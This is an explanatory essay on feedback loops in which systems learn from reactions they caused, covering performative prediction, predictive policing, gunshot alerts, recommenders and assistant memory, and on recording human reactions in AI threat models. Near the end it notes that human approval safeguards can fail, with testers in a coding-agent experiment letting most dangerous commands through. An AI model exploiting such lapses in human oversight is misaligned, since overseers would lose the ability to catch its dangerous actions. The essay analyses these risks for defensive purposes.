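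## Checking whether a system learns from reactions it caused

Prices can recover within minutes of a flash crash, but people's reactions may affect a system that learns from its records for much longer, because it treats what they did as new evidence.

A system learns from reactions it caused when it shows people something or makes a prediction about them, they respond, and it records the response as if they would have done the same anyway. The delivery platforms did this when they treated riders' hurried trips as evidence of how long a trip takes. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's judgements drifted towards an AI's, so even the answers people give without the AI may be influenced by it.

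Suppose the grocery shop's agent suggests two extras at the end of each order, soup and then bread. Customers like both equally but tend to tap whatever comes first, so out of 1,000 orders, they add soup to 80 and bread to 40. If the agent learns from these sales, it will conclude that soup is twice as popular and keep putting it first. Every record is accurate, and collecting more would only make the agent more confident. If the shop showed bread first to a random half of its customers, it would discover the mistake within a few weeks.

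### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts this problem into a general mathematical form. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume that the data depend on the model, because people react to it. They define performative risk as a model's average error on the data that appear after people have reacted to it. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model already fits the data it produces as well as any model could, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

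One of their examples, recast as a loan problem with invented numbers, shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If its predictions had no effect, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group would default. But for each point a prediction is above or below 50%, the real default rate moves another 0.3 points in the same direction. The bank first predicts 60% for the riskier group, and 63% default. It retrains and predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 64.3%. That is 14.3 points above 50%, which matches the earlier formula u/(1 − g) with a starting deviation of 10 points and a loop gain of 0.3.

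The predictions now match the outcomes exactly, so the bank has no reason to suspect a problem, even though the predictions themselves caused 4.3 of the 64.3 percentage points. The performatively optimal model predicts 75% and 25%, although the real rates are then 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 compared with 0.230) because its extreme predictions push the groups further apart, which makes each applicant easier to predict. A developer who rewards a model for accuracy alone may therefore be rewarding it for making people more predictable.

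Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the data's sensitivity, or how far the data can shift when the model changes by a small amount. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the training error around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If the ratio is 0.4, three rounds of retraining leave at most 6.4% of the original distance.

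Above the threshold, retraining may still settle, but it can also alternate between predictions forever. Suppose a traffic app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road whenever the app puts the chance at 50% or more. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays empty. Retrained on the empty road, the app predicts no jam, the drivers come back, and the next version predicts a jam again.

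Settling guarantees only that the model fits the data it helped to create. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from optimal. The 2020 paper limits the distance between the two under certain conditions, but the limit grows with ε, so the guarantee is weakest where people react most strongly. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reactions, which is false if people learn from experience. Engineers can work out γ and β from their training method, but they have to measure ε by observing people.

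### Patrols that follow their own records

In the predictive policing loop described earlier, patrols create the records that decide where the next patrols go.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the software draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The other area gets no new balls, however much crime it had that day.

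If both areas have the same crime rate, the software never learns this, and the final split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, B's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With patrols split evenly, B accounts for 52.4% of the new records. With 60% of the patrols, it accounts for 62.3%. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so the patrols keep shifting until B gets them all.

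This can be extremely slow. If the software keeps every record and starts with equal numbers, B would typically reach two-thirds of the patrols only after the number of records had grown about 1,500-fold. It happens faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California. Based on estimates of drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, and over 1,000 days the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area.

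Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But when Ensign and colleagues gave these reports the same weight as crimes officers discovered, some distortion remained. Their formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols.

To correct the loop, they discard records from each area in proportion to how often police go there. This is how it works if A gets 90% of the patrols over 1,000 days:

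| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found (10% and 11% of visits) | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The raw records make A look about eight times as dangerous as B. The remaining records have the correct ratio of 10 to 11, but this method discards about four-fifths of the data. Dividing each area's count by its share of patrols instead gives 100 and 110 and keeps all the data. With either method, a police department can correct the data before they reach the software, without access to its code. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, discarding records brought patrols close to the correct split on average, though individual runs still varied a lot.

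The correction assumes that police find crime at each area's true rate once they are there. If officers search people more readily in A, each visit produces more records, and the correction doesn't remove that distortion. It also doesn't work if police never visit an area, or if nobody logged where the patrols went.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago provides some evidence that a system's output can change how officers treat people, as well as where they go. ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags a suspicious sound, a reviewer at the company listens to it, and the city sends police if the reviewer confirms that it was gunfire.

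*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports that police responded to 50,176 alerts in 17 months and recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Excluding the about 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. An alert without recorded evidence may still have been triggered by a real gunshot.

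The office also examined 72 reports of police stops that mentioned the system but did not share a record number with any alert. In ten of them, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did during the stop, such as patting the person down. One of these ten stops led to an arrest.

The frequency of alerts depends partly on where the city put the microphones, which covered 12 of its 22 police districts. If officers search more people where alerts are common, they will probably find more weapons and drugs there, and those finds may look like separate proof that the area is dangerous. The inspector general documented the change in conduct but not this last step. A research summary from the National Institute of Justice reports that alerts led to no more enforcement than 911 calls did, but that comparison would leave out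 these stops because the officers were not responding to any particular alert.

Alerts also take officers away from other work. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used the system's gradual introduction across districts to measure its effect on 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to these calls, officers arrived 13% later, and an arrest became 9% less likely. In a 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares counted about 70 alert dispatches a day and found longer delays when fewer officers were on duty. Software that learned from arrests could treat the 9% drop as a drop in crime.

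The city switched the system off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, and finds that responses to the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots, became 2.36 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. SoundThinking, which sells the system, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the project's headline figure of 4.2 minutes comes from comparing summer with winter, and that the two sets of areas are too different to compare. The nine-month comparison avoids the first problem but not the second. Topper and Ferrazares's study is better evidence, because it follows districts that got the sensors at different times.

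The system may also have saved lives. *Study* (Hecke, 2026) reports on a working paper that estimates about 49 fewer deaths a year among shooting victims, although its researchers call the result inconclusive. Both findings could be true, since officers who reach gunfire sooner may reach other emergencies later. In November 2026, voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. If the city brings the system back, it could log officers' time and their reasons for stops from the first day.

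### What recommenders learn from clicks

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user and usually learns from what people click. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens when those clicks partly reflect earlier recommendations.

Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each user picked one item per round, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list. A user would choose the second item over the first only if it seemed at least 1.74 times as good. Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes.

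Sameness between two users is the number of items both chose divided by the number that either chose. If two people each choose ten items and have five in common, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. When the recommenders trained only once, sameness between similar users rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained every round, it kept rising for all four common kinds of recommender, without making the recommendations any more useful. Users whose choices became most like their nearest neighbour's generally got the least useful recommendations. An average would hide this loss, which probably falls mainly on people with unusual tastes.

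In a preliminary test, weighting the data differently made recommendations more useful and reduced sameness. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about users. An analyst can try other assumptions with *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that includes its own version of the model.

People who supply content also react to how a system ranks it. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that prompted interaction between users. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes internal documents showing that a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of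 its posts had risen from half to 80%.

Facebook's system then had more angry posts to choose from, so it would have recorded more comments on them even if users' tastes had stayed the same. An analyst who studied only the users would have missed the cause of the increase. This evidence comes from internal memos and interviews, so it is better for showing that publishers adapted than for measuring how much the average feed changed.

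### Why users' views may hardly change

Experiments have mostly found small effects on users' opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). They spent less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later noted that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the usual algorithmic feed may have been less harmful than at other times.

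For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views. Chaney and Stewart, who co-wrote the earlier simulation paper, also worked on this experiment.

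Audits of real recommenders have also found less harm than many people expected. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) trained bots on real users' YouTube histories, then had some of the bots follow only the recommendations. On average, those bots watched less partisan content than the real users did, so much of the partisan viewing seems to have come from the users' own choices.

Two recent experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how many hostile political posts people saw over ten days, which shifted their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that seven weeks with the algorithmic feed made some of users' political opinions more conservative, but did not change their party or how they felt about the other side. Switching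 the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

These results are all consistent with the simulation. Chaney and colleagues assumed that people's tastes never changed, but the data still became misleading because people's choices changed. Similarly, the grocery shop's agent can conclude that customers have started to prefer soup even if none of them have.

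Most of the experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while leaving the rest of the platform alone. Publishers kept writing posts to do well in the usual ranking, so people with a newest-first feed still saw those posts. Such an experiment can't measure what would happen if the ranking changed for everyone and publishers adapted. Judging by the X result, a test that switches a system off for a few weeks may also understate its past influence, because the choices people made under it remain.

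A threat model can therefore treat contaminated click data as likely and a large change in the average user's opinions as much less certain. Each claim needs separate evidence.

### Assistants that remember

An AI assistant can enter the same kind of loop without retraining, because it can store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Suppose the shop's agent offers a regular customer a 6 p.m. delivery because 7 p.m. is full. The customer accepts, and the agent notes "prefers 6 p.m." The next week, it offers 6 p.m. first, the customer accepts again, and the agent adds another note. If this happens every week, the agent has eight records after two months of a preference that the customer never expressed.

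Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that conversation may tighten such loops. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to fit the user's latest objection. The user's next question may then partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. In one of their examples, someone keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reassuring answer seems acceptable, but the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and other explanations gradually become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to test, not a measured effect, and note that the same memory can make an assistant more helpful.

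These loops are hard to see from outside. Retraining a shared model affects all its users, so a developer can compare the old version with the new one. Memory changes one user's assistant at a time, and the notes may remain when the developer replaces the model. An average over all users could stay the same while individual assistants drift in different directions. A developer could make checking easier by recording whether the user volunteered each preference or only accepted a suggestion. In the delivery example, the eight acceptances would then count as very weak evidence, and the agent could sometimes ask an open question such as "When would you like it?"

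The effects can also reach future models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that filtering AI-written text out of training data does not solve the problem, because AI may have shaped what people do before anyone records it as human behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often people delegate consequential decisions to AI. But words associated with language models have already become more common in podcasts, where people are speaking for themselves. A company that pays for new human-written data may therefore still get data influenced by AI.

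### A checklist for contaminated data

High accuracy is weak evidence that data are clean, since the bank's predictions matched the outcomes exactly. An analyst can check these things instead:

| What to check | Sign of contamination | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw before they responded | The record leaves out the options, their order or the system's suggestion | Sales of soup with no note that it came first |
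| Who or what could produce a record | Some areas, people or items had little or no chance to appear | Streets without patrols |
| How hard people looked | More records where staff searched more | Stops in areas with frequent alerts |
| A source the system doesn't influence | The two sources disagree, and the gap grows over time | Residents' reports and officers' discoveries |
| A random group with different output | People's apparent preferences change with what the system shows | Bread outsells soup when it comes first |
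| Data before and after each new version | The data move towards the new version's predictions | Defaults rise after the bank predicts more of them |
| The people who supply the content or goods | They changed what they offer to suit the system | Publishers writing angrier posts |
| Repeated confirmations | Many records trace back to one suggestion | Eight acceptances of 6 p.m. |

The random group is usually the most convincing check, because an outside event should affect both groups alike. Comparing versions is less reliable, since a holiday or a price rise could shift the data in the same week. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect when the predictions themselves caused a shift. If the organisation has no log of what the system showed, it should start one before the next retraining, because nobody can reconstruct that from the clicks alone.

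## Writing human reactions into a threat model

Finding a human reaction does little good unless someone records it where the people who approve the agent will see it, usually in the threat model. The common methods of writing threat models differ in how much they allow for human reactions.

### How hazard analysis treats people

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and records in a table how each part could fail, what would follow, and how likely and serious that is. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that "Components and events are not subject to feedback loops and other indirect interactions". The grocery shop breaks that assumption. Its lost hour would not appear in the table, because the phones work and the packers answer them, so only the agent has failed.

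An event tree starts with one event and branches at each safeguard, with a probability on every branch. People usually appear as a safeguard with a fixed error rate. Suppose an agent produces 400 wrong repair times a day and a clerk misses 5% of them, so 20 get through. If the clerk misses 30% after months of mostly correct times, 120 get through, but the tree still gives 20. Adding a second clerk with a 5% rate lowers the tree's estimate to one missed error a day, but if the second clerk trusts the first and misses 60% of the errors the first let through, 12 of those 20 remain. Some methods raise the rate for stress or time pressure, but the analyst normally sets it in advance, so it doesn't change with the errors in the tree.

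STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) analyzes control loops, in which a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes the steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the control loops, lists actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and works out how each could lead to a loss. One example is a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into park.

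This method can find harm that people's reactions cause. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. In Moscow in 2012, an airliner touched down so softly that its sensors did not register the landing, and the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

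Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They teach the method, so they have an interest in its success, and a longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily a better one. The main gap for this purpose is that a diagram doesn't show how strong a loop is. A diagram of the grocery shop would look the same whether the loop gain was 0.2 or 2.

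The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, describes everyday work rather than failures. The analyst lists what people and machines do, what each task needs, and how much it normally varies, then looks for variations that could combine. FRAM is probably the best of the four for workarounds and quiet repairs because it starts from how people really work, but it doesn't normally produce a loop gain either.

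| Method | Likely entry for the shop's ten-minute error |
|---|---|
| FMEA | Wrong time sent; customer waits longer than expected; low severity |
| Event tree | Wrong time sent; packer misses it (5%); customer waits |
| STPA | Agent sends a time that is too early while packers have no time to spare; calls take them away from packing |
| FRAM | Packing and answering the phone both vary, and both need the same three people |

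An analyst can therefore use STPA or FRAM to find the reactions, then add the numbers separately.

### What the rules and lab frameworks cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and describes risk as depending partly on who operates a system and in what social setting. An organisation that follows it has good reason to list human reactions, but must choose its own method of estimating them.

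*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which it calls feedback loops. This would cover an agent that learns from sales it caused, but not the grocery shop's phone calls, which use up staff time without entering the agent's data.

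*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the feedback-loop duty explicitly covers only systems that keep learning, though fixed models may still fall under the article's general requirement of accuracy and robustness. Another sentence in the article probably applies more broadly. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A regulator could read this to include repeat calls, but the article does not define how much amplification is too much.

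These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending regulation extended the deadlines in July 2026. The Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also provides for developers to report serious incidents, including "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A utility's phone line jamming for one evening would not meet that description, so the authorities might never hear of it unless somebody was badly hurt.

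The leading AI labs' safety policies start from what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the risks that the company tracks most closely. Two of them are that capability tests can closely track the potential for severe harm and that the harm is "Instantaneous or irremediable". Harm from human reactions often meets neither condition, because it depends on things outside the model, such as the number of phone lines, and can build up slowly while people still have time to correct it.

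OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers the original version, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The conditions may therefore change.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses "an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release. An agent that only estimates repair times would easily stay below them, however many people relied on it. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which works through people's reactions, but treats it as a kind of misuse. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all handle less severe risks through other policies, so a low-capability agent may still be examined,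 but it won't appear in the documents that get the most outside attention.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more room for considering human reactions. It requires regular reports on the risk that remains after the company's safeguards, including a discussion of how effective those safeguards are. If a safeguard relies on people approving an agent's actions, any evidence that they approve nearly everything after an hour belongs in that discussion.

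### A template entry

None of these methods or rules provides a ready-made entry for a human reaction. A usable one has ten fields:

- **Trigger:** the output or error that people react to, as they see it.
- **Who reacts:** one group, since two groups rarely react in the same way.
- **Direction:** amplification, damping, masking or a mixture.
- **Gain range:** a low and a high estimate, with the unit.
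- **Delay:** the time from the trigger to the reaction's effect.
- **Capacity used:** the limited resource that the reaction takes up.
- **What hides it:** the reason it might not appear in the usual records.
- **Warning sign:** a number that someone can check while there is still time to act.
- **Limit:** what will slow or stop the reaction.
- **Owner:** the person with the authority to apply the limit.

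It is easy to name the wrong owner in the last field. The operations team, for example, is not the owner if it needs a director's approval to change a customer message and the director is asleep during storms.

### A power utility's repair times

Suppose a power utility uses an AI agent to text customers an estimated repair time after a storm. Its estimates are 10% too short, so it tells customers that a 240-minute repair will take 216 minutes. This error alone doesn't lengthen anyone's outage. The call centre gets 600 new calls an hour and can answer 800.

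On an ordinary day, 12% of calls lead to another call, so the formula for repeat load gives a total of 600/(1 − 0.12), or 682 calls an hour. After the storm, customers are without power for 24 minutes past the time given in the message. The repeat rate rises to 30%, which raises the load to 857 calls an hour. The queue then grows by 57 calls an hour, so after four hours a new caller waits 17 minutes. An estimate that was 10% too long would probably have caused few calls, since the power would have come back before most people had a reason to call.

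Crews also react, marking jobs as closed in the computer before the work is finished because managers compare their times with the agent's estimates. Local officials call the utility to ask that their own districts go first.

| Field | Customers ring again | Crews close jobs early | Officials ask for priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The promised time passes | A job is about to run over the estimate | A district misses its promised time |
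| Who reacts | Households without power | Repair crews | Mayors and council staff |
| Direction | Amplification | Masking, then amplification when the agent retrains | Mostly amplification; damping if they know of an urgent case |
| Gain range | 0.2–0.4 repeat calls per call | 0.2–0.6 minutes of new error per minute | 0.6–1.5 new requests per request |
| Delay | Minutes | Weeks | About an hour |
| Capacity used | Call takers | Accurate repair records | Crew time |
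| What hides it | Each call gets a new reference number | The job shows as complete | Requests go to managers' own phones |
| Warning sign | Repeat rate above 20% | Meters without power after a job closes | More than three diversions in two hours |
| Limit | Stop sending exact times | Close a job only when meters show power | One person approves diversions, for danger to life only |
| Owner | Call centre manager on duty | Head of field operations | Storm manager on duty |

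The warning level for the phones is 20%, below the tipping point of 25%, to give the manager time to act. Testing has to show whether these limits work.

The crews' reaction is the least visible. Suppose the agent always predicts 10% less than the recorded repair time, and crews close a job early by half the gap between the true time and the agent's estimate. For the 240-minute repair, the agent first estimates 216 minutes. The gap is 24 minutes, so crews close the job 12 minutes early, after 228. The agent retrains on that record and estimates 205 minutes, which widens the gap to 35. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the gap settles at 24/(1 − 0.45), or about 44 minutes.

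By then the estimate is 196 minutes, which is 18% too optimistic. But the records list the repair as 218 minutes, so a manager who compares the two still finds an error of 10%. The agent has become much worse, but its measured accuracy hasn't changed. The manager would find the problem by checking the utility's electricity meters, which record when the power actually came back.

Closing jobs early also makes repeat calls look like new faults. When a customer whose street is still dark rings again, the original job is closed, so the computer logs a new one. If this adds 30 apparently new calls an hour, the load rises from 857 to 900. A manager would see a 5% increase in faults and might blame the storm.

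When an official asks for priority, the diverted crew loses an hour to driving and setting up, which makes three later jobs run past their promised times. Each request leads to an average of 0.6 more requests if officials ask for priority after one in five of these late jobs, and 1.5 more if they ask after half.

### How the ranking changes

Comparing the optimistic times with two other errors the agent might make in a storm shows the effect on priorities. The agent could leave a fault off the repair list, and 200 homes would wait three extra hours until a supervisor's check caught it. It could also send a crew to the wrong address, and 150 homes would wait two extra hours.

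People limit the effects of both errors. Residents call about the missing fault, and staff add it to the list after about 45 minutes, or an hour with the longer phone queue. The misdirected crew finds nothing wrong, radios the control room and reaches the correct location 40 minutes late.

The optimistic times have the opposite effect. Suppose they directly prompt four requests from officials. With a gain of 0.6, the total reaches ten requests. With a gain of 1.5, requests continue until all 25 districts have asked. If the utility grants every request, and each diversion makes 60 homes wait another hour, the added wait totals between 600 and 1,500 household-hours.

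| Agent's error | Extra household-hours without power, ignoring reactions | Including reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a fault off the list | 600 | About 200 |
| Sends a crew to the wrong address | 300 | 100 |
| Repair times 10% too optimistic | 0 | 600–1,500 |

The error that ranked last in the first ranking comes first in the second, as long as a storm has at least four diversions. If the storm manager refused every diversion, the error would drop back to last, with only the 60 or so household-hours that the phone queue adds to the missing fault. The rule on diversions, rather than the agent, may therefore be the most useful thing to fix.

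The ranking also depends on the unit. Household-hours leave out the danger to a caller who has to wait 17 minutes to report a live cable on the ground. An analyst should rank threats to life separately, because hours of delay are a poor measure of an electrocution.

Some organisations rank hazards with a Risk Priority Number, which usually multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A guide from the Finnish research centre VTT uses this approach to pick out the most critical results of an STPA. People's reactions can change all three scores, so the analyst should score each error twice, first on its own and then with the reactions included. For example, when the crews close early, the optimistic times become more serious and harder to detect.

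### When to stop adding reactions

Everyone in the utility example prompts reactions from someone else. Journalists phone about the delays, landlords phone on behalf of their tenants, and staff who dread the next storm may call in sick. Thomas's goals for a more formal way of building scenarios include finding gaps and reducing repetition. These two goals conflict unless the analyst has a rule for when to stop tracing reactions.

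A workable rule is to stop adding reactions to the model when all those left out, added together at the top of their ranges, would not change a decision. The decisions to check are how the risks rank, whether a load exceeds capacity, whether a loop gain exceeds 1, and which limits the organisation needs.

It is important to add the reactions together, because ten that are each negligible can matter as a group. On an ordinary day the utility's repeat rate is 12% and its tipping point is 25%. If journalists could add at most 1 percentage point, landlords 2 and worried relatives 3, the rate would reach 18% and the load 732, so the analyst can leave all three out. If posts on social media could add another 10 points, the rate would pass the tipping point, reaching 28% with a load of 833, so that reaction needs its own entry.

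After the storm the line is already over capacity, so another small amplifying reaction wouldn't change the decision to act, but a damping one might. If enough customers checked a website instead of ringing, the repeat rate could fall from 30% to 20% and the load to 750. Once a model predicts trouble, the analyst should spend the remaining time looking for reactions that would prevent it.

The analyst should keep a reaction in the threat model even if it looks small when it hides errors, because the data used to judge its size may be wrong, or when the high estimate for its loop gain is above 1. Entries with the same capacity, delay and limit can be merged, such as landlords and relatives who call the same phone line. The analyst should revisit the list when the capacity, the exposure share or the agent changes, or when the measured load falls outside the predicted range.

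### Which paths could become catastrophic

Most amplified errors end in an unpleasant evening. Three tests pick out the paths that could end much worse, and a path has to meet all of them to count as a potential runaway:

1. The loop gain is above 1.
2. Nothing naturally stops the growth before severe harm occurs.
3. The error grows faster than people can correct it.

The third test depends on the length of a round. If each round takes time d, the new error after time t is g^(t/d) times the original. At a gain of 1.5 with one-hour rounds, it grows about fivefold in four hours, which leaves people time to meet. With one-minute rounds, it would grow about 190,000-fold in half an hour, so in practice some limit would stop the growth first. The second test is whether that happens before or after the severe harm.

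The utility's customers don't meet the first test, since their gain is at most 0.4. Their queue can still grow while the line is over capacity, but by a steady number of calls each hour. The officials may meet the first test but not the other two, because there are only 25 of them and one manager can refuse their requests within minutes.

A more worrying path would start if the agent wrongly warned two million households that the power would fail at 6 p.m. Suppose one in ten plugs in an electric car at once, drawing 7 kilowatts. That adds 1,400 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. The agent detects that supplies are now tight and sends a stronger warning, so more people plug in. The gain could be above 1 for a while, and the grid might fail before every household with an electric car had plugged it in. Grid operators have equipment that automatically disconnects some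 customers to keep the power on for the rest, so this path may not meet the second test, but an analyst should check that with the operators. Exposure share is decisive here, because a warning to 5% of those households would add only 70 megawatts.

The tests can miss harm that accumulates at a steady rate. The convictions that relied on Horizon data built up over many years, and that harm was severe whether or not the loop gain was above 1. For steady harm, the analyst should multiply the harm per month by the number of months it could continue unnoticed. Masking matters more than speed in such cases because it determines how long the error lasts.

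"Severe" also needs a definition. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On the available evidence, London's ambulance failure and the stopped robotaxis fell far below that. A utility should probably choose a lower threshold for its own threat model, such as a single preventable death.

### Whether human reactions belong in threat models

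Supporters argue that a threat model that leaves out human reactions gives a false picture of where harm comes from. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that people and companies adapt to AI systems and to the rules about them, so harm can appear late, in a different place, or in a larger form. An organisation may then comply with more rules while the harm moves elsewhere instead of decreasing. In a small example of this, the utility's crews meet their time targets by making the records wrong.

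Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish sudden systemic failures, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow damage to society. They focus on interacting AI agents and identify risks by constructing scenarios. These are good evidence that such failures are conceivable, but not that they are likely. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, argues from an engineering perspective that people's decisions change the data and incentives around a model, so a small design choice can have lasting effects that no test of the model alone would reveal.

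Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise an agent's steps one at a time, but the harm comes from the whole sequence, and a record of 47 approvals doesn't show where they lead. Most of Huang's cases are mistakes by agents rather than people's reactions to them. They support tracking the total outcome, but they don't show that people made the errors grow. The call records from London and the San Francisco dispatchers' time on hold are better evidence for that.

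Critics say a model of human reactions can't be falsified, which is a fair complaint about any threat model that consists only of arrows. Any outcome fits such a model, as amplification if the error grows, damping if it shrinks, or masking if nothing happens. The utility's entry can be tested because it includes a prediction. With times 10% too optimistic and 600 new calls an hour, the load should be between 750 and 1,000. If it stays at 690 in the next two storms, the entry is wrong. A claim of masking must also be testable, so the record where the hidden error should appear, such as the meters, must be specified in advance.

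Precise numbers can still be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Everyone could see that the estimate was wrong, and the most anyone can ask of an early estimate of loop gain is that its errors be as easy to see.

The complaint that the analysis has no end is easier to answer. Paz writes that mapping a system "does not seek exhaustive prediction", and Basir likewise aims to find the most important feedback paths rather than all of them. Those aims are sensible, but an analyst with a deadline needs a firmer limit, which the stopping rule is meant to provide. However, the rule works only on reactions that someone has thought of, so it can't rule out a large one that nobody listed.

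The most serious objection is that a lab has a limited number of people who can assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and studying phone queues would take time from that work. Anthropic's policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most, and its first risk report under the current approach covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That focus seems right for a lab. The lab doesn't know how many call takers a utility has, and the utility can't test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, so each should mostly analyse what it can measure.

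This division of work has one exception. When a lab relies on people to catch dangerous actions, their reactions are part of the safeguard, so the lab should include them even in a narrow threat model. The testers in the coding-agent experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. A lab that assumed people would reject most of them would underestimate a catastrophic risk.

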